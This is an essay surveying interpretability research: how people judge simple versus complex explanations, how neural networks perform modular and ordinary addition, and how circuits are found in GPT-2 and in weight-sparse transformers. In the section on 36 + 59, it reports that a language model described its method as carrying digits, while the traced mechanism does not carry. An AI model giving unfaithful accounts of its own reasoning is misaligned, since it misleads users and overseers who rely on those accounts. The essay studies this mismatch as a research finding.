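In these puzzles, the explanation with the fewest causes also leaves the fewest causes unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) separated these two properties in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*. In one version of their puzzle, two diseases together produce the symptoms, and a third disease can cause both of them. Participants could decide that Treda had all three diseases, or that Treda had only the first two and had developed them independently. The three-disease explanation leaves only one cause unexplained, while the two-disease explanation leaves two. 83% of participants chose the three-disease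 explanation.

In the other version, one disease produces both symptoms, and a second disease may or may not have caused it. Both explanations leave one cause unexplained, and participants split almost evenly, with 44% choosing the longer one. If people only counted causes, they would have preferred the shorter explanation in both versions. Only 36 people passed the reading checks in this experiment, but a follow-up with 291 people produced the same pattern, even though participants had seen how often the diseases occurred together.

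This kind of simplicity differs from low mechanistic complexity, which depends on every component. An account that traces ten components of a network back to one feature of the input could seem simpler than one with three unrelated components.

Choosing an explanation can also change how people remember the evidence. Lombrozo showed some participants a series of aliens and later asked how common each disease had been. In the version where the two-disease diagnosis was twice as probable, people who had chosen the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while everyone else estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. Pacer and Lombrozo then varied whether people chose an explanation before or after recalling how common the diseases were. When the evidence didn't favour the explanation with fewer unexplained causes, people who chose it misremembered the evidence more if they chose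 first. This suggests that the choice itself causes part of the distortion.

### What an explanation rules out

One reason for the preference may be that people pay too little attention to the causes an explanation says are absent. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, tested this with questions about antique clocks that run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears make a clock run slow, and a winding malfunction makes it skip hours. In one condition, each fault occurs in 80% of clocks, independently of the others. The two explanations then have these probabilities:

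- misplaced spring-plugs and no other fault: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2%
- worn gears and a winding malfunction, but no misplaced spring-plugs: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%

The second explanation is four times as probable, because faults are rarely absent and the first explanation, a single fault, requires two absences. But participants favoured the single fault on average, with a mean answer of 1.1 on a scale from −5 to 5 where positive numbers favour it. When each fault occurred in only 20% of clocks, which makes the single fault four times as probable, the average was 1.8. Many participants seem to have compared only the faults present in each explanation. The bias was weaker in later studies in which the absences mattered more to the result.

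Explanations of neural networks also imply that the parts they leave out don't matter. For example, a diagram of a circuit with five attention heads implies that the behaviour doesn't need the other heads, but someone who only looks at the diagram may not think to ask about them.

### When people prefer more detail

People don't always prefer simple explanations. Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked questions about real events, such as why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of a one-child policy. Participants preferred answers that gave more causes. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, suggest that this is because the events were more complicated than Treda's symptoms. They propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as what it explains.

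To test this, the researchers wrote short scenarios with either one or three details. In one scenario, a university is having a great year because it has entered a national ranking, and the longer version adds good graduate employment and a strong new class. On a scale from 1 to 9, people expected a satisfying explanation to have a complexity of 5.59 for scenarios with three details and 4.95 for those with one. People also expected a more complex explanation when a scenario mixed good and bad news, even when the number of details stayed the same.

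The results were less clear when 523 people rated actual explanations. Each additional point of complexity, as judged by independent raters, increased satisfaction by 0.52 points for the longer scenarios and 0.24 for the shorter ones. If people wanted simple explanations for simple events, satisfaction should not have increased with complexity for the shorter scenarios. However, earlier participants had written the explanations, and the more complex ones tended to describe the same number of causes in greater depth, so readers may have been responding to the extra care or detail.

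Liquin and Lombrozo found that preferences also depend on how causes combine. In their experiment with 544 adults, the preference for simplicity was strongest when people chose between one cause of two separate effects and two causes with one effect each. It reversed when the more complex explanation gave two causes that were each enough on their own. *Opponent uses of simplicity and complexity in causal explanation* (2017) found a stronger preference for simplicity with physical systems than with social ones. The preference changes with the subject and the question, so we can't correct for it as a general bias.

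### Learned rules that seem right

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) asked people to compare rules that machine-learning programs had found in data. They distinguish a rule's comprehensibility, which is how accurately people can apply it, from its plausibility. For example, anyone can apply the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, but few people would believe it.

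The rules predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, the number of traffic deaths in a country, the quality of life in a city, and critics' ratings of a film. Each pair contained a short rule and a longer one that covered the same or a similar number of cases. The researchers chose topics that people could understand but in which they couldn't reliably judge whether a rule was true, and told participants not to check the facts. Across five experiments, they collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people. They found no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four topics people preferred the longer ones.

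Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two events together are more likely than one of them. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would break off relations with it than that the United States would break off relations. The comparison with rules is imperfect, though, because an extra condition doesn't make a rule less likely to be right, as an extra event makes a story less probable. It makes the rule apply to fewer cases, and the longer rule may be right about those cases more often, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake.

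The wording can matter more than the length. In an earlier study by Paulheim, people gave high ratings to the rule that life is good in cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics, and low ratings to a rule based on the number of records made and organisations in a city. Both rules separated the cities well, but only the first sounds like a reason why life is good there. A model that relied on the number of records would be hard to explain both faithfully and convincingly.

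### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also be wrong about whether they understand an explanation. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices worked and rate their understanding again. Their ratings fell because trying to write the steps had revealed gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures and stories, and strongest when people could see a mechanism at work.

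The illusion occurs with simple mechanisms too, such as a zip, which has few parts. Being able to see the parts may even encourage it, because people can mistake seeing them for knowing how they work. If so, a clear diagram of a circuit could also make readers overconfident.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether people without technical training overestimate their understanding of a machine-learning model when they use explanations of it. The explanations came from SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction into contributions from each input. Participants had to work out from these separate cases how the model behaved in general. In a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. Each explanation was easy to read but covered only one prediction,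 and people had apparently assumed they knew more about the whole model than they did.

### Clarity as a reason to stop looking

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that this kind of mistake can be hard to escape. Nobody has time to investigate everything, and Nguyen thinks people often stop when an idea feels clear. This usually makes sense, because real understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see connections and explain them to others. But an inaccurate system of ideas can produce the same feeling of ease. Someone who designs a system to feel clear, without caring whether it is true, has an advantage over someone who has to get the facts right. People who accept it may stop investigating before they find its flaws. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical targets that bureaucracies use to measure success.

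If developers keep the explanations that users rate most highly, they will select for a feeling of clarity, whether or not the explanations are faithful and even if no one intends to deceive. Explanations don't have to be simple to create this feeling. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. The experiment tested judgments about the accuracy of answers, not the faithfulness of explanations, but faithfulness is usually harder for a reader to check.

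A reader's sense of understanding is weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful when unfaithful explanations often produce it too. Suppose that half of all explanations are faithful, and that 80% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones seem clear. Then an explanation that seems clear has a 57% chance of being faithful, only slightly above the original 50%. If developers polish the unfaithful explanations until 80% of them seem clear as well, the chance falls back to 50%. Asking readers to write out the steps, as Rozenblit and Keil did, can reveal whether they have understood an explanation, but they can also reproduce every step of an unfaithful one.

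## Networks that add: one skill, several explanations

Addition is a useful case for comparing explanations because anyone can check the answers, and researchers have explained in several ways, at very different lengths, how neural networks do it. Much of this work is about modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, to add 5 and 4 modulo 7, we divide their sum, 9, by 7 and keep the remainder, 2.

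### Adding angles on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By examining the weights and activity, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does:

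1. It turns each input into a point on a circle. The number *a* becomes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* is the frequency, which is how many times the points go round the circle as *a* runs through all 113 values.
2. Attention heads and neurons combine the two points into cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)), in line with two trigonometric identities:

   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)·cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)·sin(*wb*)

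   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)·cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)·sin(*wb*)

3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.
4. The network does this at five frequencies and adds the results to get a score for each *c*. The highest score is its answer.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand modulo 7. With *k* = 1, each step from one number to the next is a turn of about 51.4°. The number 5 becomes the point (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). Putting these into the identities gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. The possible answers then get these scores:

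| Frequencies used | 0 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | **2** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | **3** | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give 2 the highest score, but each extra frequency widens the gap between 2 and the other answers. The extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is large. With 113 points on the circle and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the next-best answers score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result.

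### One sentence and 226,700 weights

"It adds angles on a circle" tells a reader more than the parity sentence did, because it describes an algorithm as well as the outputs. But the network that carries out this algorithm has many more parts than the sentence suggests:

| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Frequencies the network relies on | 5 |
| Directions of neuron activity that determine the scores | 10 |
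| Neurons | 512 |
| Neurons whose activity mostly follows a single frequency | 433 |
| Possible inputs | 12,769 |
| Weights, calculated from the network's dimensions | about 226,700 |

The network has almost 18 weights for each of the 12,769 rows that a lookup table for this task would have. Even so, the short summary passed demanding tests. A formula with one coefficient for each of the five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with simple wave formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. When they removed the ten directions, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

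Some replacements improved the network. Replacing the network's own scores with the five-frequency formula, for example, reduced the loss by about 80%. This is good evidence that the network's performance comes from the five frequencies. But it also shows that the formula leaves out something the network does, because a complete description would have the same loss as the network.

The training run also shows why behaviour alone couldn't have revealed the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually formed the circular mechanism, and finally lost the memorised answers because of a penalty on large weights. Its answers to the training pairs stayed correct throughout the last two stages, even though the mechanism producing them changed.

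For a while, the problem looked solved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) described the algorithm as "completely understandable".

### The clock and the pizza

A few months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers that added perfectly modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and worked like the network that Nanda and colleagues had studied, using a method the paper called the clock. The other had its attention fixed to give every input the same weight, which removed the network's easiest way to multiply cosines. It also placed the numbers on circles, but it used a different method, called the pizza.

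The pizza method finds the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies halfway between the two angles or directly opposite, and in either case doubling its angle gives the sum. But if the two points are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre of the circle, where its direction is hard to read. The scores at one frequency are:

clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

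pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. With *k* = 1, the clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza method gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, even though the sums are different.

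Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping one circle at a time and discarding the rest of the network's representation of the numbers. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the second network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With one circle, that network was right only 32.8% of the time, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs. The full network avoids these failures by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

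The one-sentence summary loosely fits both networks. But someone who knows only the summary has no reason to expect trouble with nearly opposite inputs, so the difference matters to anyone predicting what happens when part of the network fails.

Other networks fitted neither description. When Zhong and colleagues varied network width and attention strength, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles. For networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers in lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their test for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used a messier version of the same methods.

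### How the neurons double an angle

The pizza method depends on doubling the midpoint's angle. Zhong and colleagues had run every input to check that the neurons do this, which showed that the doubling happens but not how. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights.

They found that each neuron has a preferred direction. The neuron is most active when the midpoint lies in that direction, and it pushes the output towards twice that angle. If the midpoint is at 30°, neurons with a preferred direction of 30° are the most active, and they push the output towards 60°. Neurons with preferred directions of 0° and 60° are less active, but equally active as each other. They push the output towards 0° and 120°, which average to 60°. The combined push of all the neurons is therefore towards about 60°.

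If there were infinitely many neurons, with their preferred directions φ spread evenly around the circle, the sum would become an integral. For a midpoint at angle *s*, it is

∫ ReLU(cos(*s* − φ)) · cos(2φ − *wc*) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2*s* − *wc*)

where φ runs once around the circle. Since 2*s* equals *w*(*a*+*b*), give or take a full turn, this is the score that the network needs. A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each one acts like a rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. With eight evenly spaced neurons, the result can be wrong by as much as 18% of its maximum. With 16, the error is at most 4%.

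Yip and colleagues measured an error of 3% to 5% in their main network, which divides 512 neurons among four frequencies. They could prove only that the error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, the neurons' input and output frequencies always matched, and 78 of those 100 closely followed the angle-doubling rule at every main frequency. So the explanation fits about half of the networks well, even though they all had the same design and task.

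The neurons also contain weaker waves, usually at twice their main frequency. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind and concluded that they contributed little to the answers, because the three main circles were enough for 99.7% accuracy. (In another of their tests, keeping the six strongest directions in the representation gave 91.4%.) But Yip and colleagues found that these weaker waves raise the right answer's score when the two inputs are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza method is weak.

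As a result, the clock formula fits the complete scores of their pizza network better than the pizza formula does, explaining 98% of the variance (R²) compared with 86%. But for the part of the calculation that doubles the angle, the pizza formula fits better, explaining 99% compared with 85%. Anyone who looked only at the outputs would have chosen the wrong algorithm, even with a score for every possible answer.

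### One template for both algorithms

The explanations had become longer and more varied. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to bring them together in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They compared the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 5 is odd and divisible by 3. The odd numbers are 1, 3 and 5, and the numbers divisible by 3 are 0 and 3, so the number must be 3.

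This requires a modulus that splits into smaller factors, but 59 and 113 are prime. McCracken and colleagues suggest that networks instead use approximate groups of numbers close together on one of the circles. In the modulo 7 example, 2 sits between 1 and 3 at frequency 1. At frequency 2, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so 2 sits between 5 and 6. The groups {1, 2, 3} and {5, 2, 6} have only 2 in common.

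McCracken and colleagues prove that if the neurons follow waves and the frequencies are random, the number of frequencies needed to put the right answer clearly ahead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every rival by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies for a modulus of 113, which is about as many as we would expect from the theory.

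McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers under many settings. In nearly all the one-layer networks, the neurons' activity was close to simple waves. In the simpler networks of every depth, replacing the neurons' activity with fitted waves left accuracy at 100%. Deeper transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer. The researchers don't know why adding layers, or letting the network learn its own representation of the inputs, makes it use a few frequencies instead of all of them. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs.

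Their template covers both the clock and pizza methods because it leaves out how a network combines the two inputs. This makes it better for describing what networks have in common, but it doesn't replace the more detailed accounts. Someone who wants to know whether a network is more likely to get 6 + 3 wrong than 5 + 4 still has to find out which method it uses.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives another high-level account, which compares the network's answer to a majority vote. Each neuron raises the scores of several answers, depending on its frequency and preferred direction, but only the right answer is raised across all frequencies and directions. When a network is wide enough to include every frequency evenly, the total score is high for the right answer and equally low for all others, as in the last row of the modulo 7 table.

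Explanations of networks that learn other operations had similar gaps. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that earlier researchers claimed to understand these networks but missed much of their internal structure.

### Ordinary addition on a helix

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, so the same network handles addition and everything else they do. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, each with 6 to 8 billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

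The researchers found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 shows the last digit, and the line shows roughly how large the number is. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, or helix. On this account, the model places the two numbers being added on helices, combines them into the helix for their sum, and reads the answer from it.

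To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum such as 12 + 59 and replaced its internal state for the first number with a reconstruction of the state for another, such as 36. They measured how much this raised the score of the new right answer, 95. Inserting the real state for the new number raised the score by 8.34. A reconstruction from the helix, which needs only nine numbers, raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than that summary on three other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, so the model's states for numbers probably have other structure that addition doesn't need.

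The researchers found that attention heads in GPT-J move the helices to the end of the prompt, a set of middle layers builds the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. They estimated the importance of about 442,000 neurons, kept the top 4,587 and set the rest to their average activity. The model could still complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing the activity of the important neurons with formulas based on the helix preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with their real activity.

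These formulas are much longer than the phrase "rotation on a helix" suggests. Each neuron's formula has 27 adjustable numbers, so 4,587 neurons need about 124,000 numbers, not counting the weights that connect the neurons to later layers. A table of answers to all 10,000 sums would contain far fewer numbers. The formulas have a regular form, which may help a reader understand them, but the short explanation works only with a long list of fitted values.

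Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method a version of the clock. But they couldn't isolate the calculation that turns two helices into one, which is the step where the clock and the pizza differ. Their replacement tests also used only sums that the model got right, so the tests don't explain its wrong answers. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other models, and the researchers suggest the clock may be one of several methods working together.

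### A collection of rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had given a very different account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that language models do arithmetic with many neurons that each follow a rough rule, not with a single procedure. One neuron might raise the scores of answers in the nineties, while another raises the scores of answers ending in 5. Neither rule alone is enough to add 36 and 59, but 95 is the only answer that fits both.

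Each rule is easy to understand, but the difficulty comes from how many there are. The labels can also be incomplete. Nikankin and colleagues labelled one neuron in layer 30 as supporting results from 4 to 6 and results matching the pattern "005". The ten numbers it supported most strongly included 5, 05 and 005, but also 948 and 891, which fit neither label.

The helix and the rules of thumb could both describe the same neuron. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers can peak at 5, 15, 25 and so on. If a neuron responds only at those peaks, it responds only to results that end in 5, which is a rule of thumb. Similarly, the peak of a wave that repeats every 100 numbers can pick out a range, such as the nineties. The two accounts would still predict different patterns of weaker activity, because a wave falls gradually from its peak, while a rule about the nineties treats 90 and 89 as completely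 different.

The rules of thumb could also describe how a model carries out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate, much as the rectangles describe how a pizza network doubles an angle. This is only a possibility, because neither group derived the other's description from its own.

### What a model does with 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. It uses attribution graphs, which map how a model's features influence one another. One path in the model estimates the size of the answer, while a parallel path uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit is 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

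The estimate can be rough. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. An estimate of 92, for example, is wrong on its own but gives 95 when combined with the last digit.

When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had used the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. This method predicts the right answer to any sum, and most readers would find it more plausible than the real mechanism because it is how they add. But the paths the researchers traced don't carry a one, so the model's account is behaviourally faithful but not mechanistically faithful.

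Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how models develop their own strategies for solving problems during training. A model can probably learn to describe carrying from the many texts that teach it, yet learn to add by whatever method helps it predict the next word, because nothing in ordinary training forces the description to match the method.

Both accounts of 36 + 59 take about two sentences and are easy to follow, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer the true one. The traced account also doesn't explain how the model produces its estimate, which might involve a helix, a set of rules of thumb or something else. Tracing one sum can't show how often the same two paths give the right answer for other sums.

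### Different models, different methods

Even a good explanation of one model may not apply to another. Language models read text in tokens, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the way numbers are split into tokens affects how networks trained only on addition learn to add. If a long number takes up several tokens, the network has to compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000, which leads it to represent numbers on circles. If every number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation the network learns depends on the training method.

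Different networks can also solve the same problem differently. Working out which month comes five months after October is addition modulo 12, so a circle with 12 positions would be enough. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1-8B instead adds in base 10 (10 + 5 = 15) and then converts the total to the third month, March. The model uses the same addition mechanism for days and hours, and the researchers found 28 neurons that write to the waves involved. "It adds angles on a circle" is still partly right, but the circles are the ones for ordinary numbers, and the summary leaves out the conversion at the end.

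### When a longer explanation is worth it

Adding detail to an explanation of a network is worthwhile if it correctly predicts something the shorter version gets wrong. The pizza formula adds one factor to the clock formula and no new fitted numbers, yet it raises the share of variance explained from 75% to 99% when researchers isolate a circle, and it predicts which inputs will fail. The 27 numbers for each neuron in GPT-J are harder to justify, because that many adjustable values can fit many patterns. A stronger test would be to fit the formulas on some sums and see whether they predict the neurons' activity on others, then do the same with the rules of thumb.

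To choose between two equally short explanations, researchers need an intervention for which the explanations predict different results. Changing only the model's information about a last digit could distinguish carrying from parallel paths. Changing a whole input, such as the 36 in 36 + 59, doesn't help, because both methods give the right answer to the new sum. Suppose a researcher takes a model that is adding 39 and 56 and replaces its internal signal for the last digit of 39 with the signal for a 1, leaving its signal for the number's approximate size alone. A model that carries would add 1 and 6 to get 7, have nothing to carry, add 3 and 5 to get 8, and answer 87. A model with parallel paths would still estimate about 95 but would need a number ending in 7, so it would answer 97, the closest one.

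## Circuits in language models, their size and their readability

Researchers can study the whole of a network that only does addition, but a language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks. They therefore look for the circuit behind one behaviour at a time. A circuit's size is easy to measure, but a small circuit may still be hard to understand.

### How researchers find a circuit

The search usually goes like this:

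1. Choose a task with a clear right answer and write many prompts for it.
2. Choose a measure of performance, such as the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one.
3. Ablate components and see how much performance falls.
4. Keep the smallest set of components that still does the task after the ablation of everything else.

The circuit's size depends on these choices. For example, a stricter performance target gives a larger circuit. Step 4 is only approximate in practice because the smallest circuit is so hard to find. Researchers often check that the circuit is *necessary* as well as sufficient, by ablating it and seeing whether the rest of the model fails.

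### Twenty-six attention heads

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Ana and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to". The right answer is Ana, the indirect object. The paper summarised the model's method in three steps: find the names, drop any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name.

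The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues sorted these 26 into seven groups. Duplicate-token heads detect that Ben has appeared before, and previous-token heads and induction heads together detect the same thing in another way. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, Ben) use this information to keep later heads from attending to Ben. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers push the output away from the right name, and eight backup name movers take over if researchers ablate the main ones.

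The three-step summary leaves out these last ten heads. It also describes a method that always gives the expected name, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small does so on only about 80% of prompts. Someone who used the summary to predict the model's answers would be wrong about one time in five. The circuit has only 26 heads, but they contain about 5.1 million weights. Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was sufficient, complete and free of unnecessary heads, and reported that the results supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

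### Training a model to have few connections

Wang and colleagues studied an existing model, whereas Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained new models at OpenAI so that their circuits would be easier to isolate. According to the superposition hypothesis, a dense network squeezes the calculations of a much larger, sparser one into too few neurons, which may be why ordinary networks are hard to read. Giving each neuron only a few connections makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

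The researchers trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. In one, the model has to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways.

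Their nodes are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that carries information between layers. An edge is one nonzero weight. For each task, a program froze all other nodes at their average activity and searched for the fewest nodes that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token.

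The resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted Python equally well. They were also necessary, since ablating them severely damaged the model's performance. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improved its code prediction and shrank its circuits. However, as with a larger dictionary of features, recording which weights are nonzero takes more bits in a larger model. The circuits for individual tasks can therefore shrink while the description length of the whole model grows.

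### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign shows which kind was used.

A later attention head uses the first signal to determine which position to attend to, and copies the second signal from there. If the code so far is `print('hello`, the detector is active at the opening quotation mark, so the head attends to that position and copies a negative value to the end of the text. This value raises the score of the single quotation mark and lowers that of the double one.

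The explanation "it finds the opening mark and copies its type" is short, and each half corresponds to particular weights. The neurons and channels involved have 41 edges in total, so someone could list them all and look for the nine that matter. It is a small simplification to treat the head's query, the signal that determines what the head looks for, as constant. When Gao and colleagues held the query constant on all kinds of code, the loss rose by about 18% as much as when they removed the head's output, so the query's small variations have some effect.

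### Counting brackets

In another task, the model has to end a Python list with one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is inside another list. The circuit has seven nodes and four edges in the researchers' diagram. A detector responds to each opening bracket, and an attention head averages the detector's activity over all the tokens so far. The average indicates how deeply nested the list is. A second head predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

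The model uses an average, which behaves differently from a count in long texts, so the natural description that it counts brackets is inaccurate. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, and the model closes it as if it were flat.

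Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete, unablated model. Errors increased as activity fell in the channel that holds the average. The researchers also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too, which suggests that they use a similar method, although other methods could also get worse with length. Someone who had learned only that the model counts would not have expected any of these failures. "It averages the opening brackets" is a better explanation, and it is just as short and easy to understand.

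The diagram is simpler than the mechanism, though. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges, because they seemed redundant, and increased the strength of some remaining nodes to compensate. In one check, they replaced a supposedly redundant signal with a rescaled copy of an earlier one. The loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the signal, so the copy preserved most, but not all, of the signal's effect.

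Gao and colleagues described a third circuit more tentatively. It tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns it a value, and another later uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The two heads use seven channels with 100 edges. The researchers say the circuit isn't perfectly separated into parts with clear meanings.

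### Smaller circuits with less readable nodes

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. The reduction in size is an average over 20 tasks, but the evidence that people can understand the circuits comes from three that the researchers chose because they looked simple. They spent roughly a day of a researcher's time on each. That evidence also comes from the people who built the models, and no independent readers tried to use the explanations.

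Another of their measurements suggests that the parts of smaller circuits may even be harder to read. A node that works like a switch is easier to describe because its strength doesn't need explaining. The researchers forced every node in each circuit to take one of only two values and measured how well the circuit still worked. The results were noisy, but for models of the same total size, circuits generally worked better under this restriction when the model had more nonzero weights, which also made the circuits larger. Some nodes that failed the test were still understandable, such as one in the bracket task with three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

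Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers. Training on more data improved the models but generally enlarged their circuits. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. Gao and colleagues expect circuits made of such small nodes to be extremely large for complex behaviours in more capable models. They also say that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

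Since a sparse model can't replace a frontier model, researchers tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the two side by side, with translators between their internal activity at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. In follow-up research, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines even smaller units, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes sparse models as a controlled testbed for interpretability methods.

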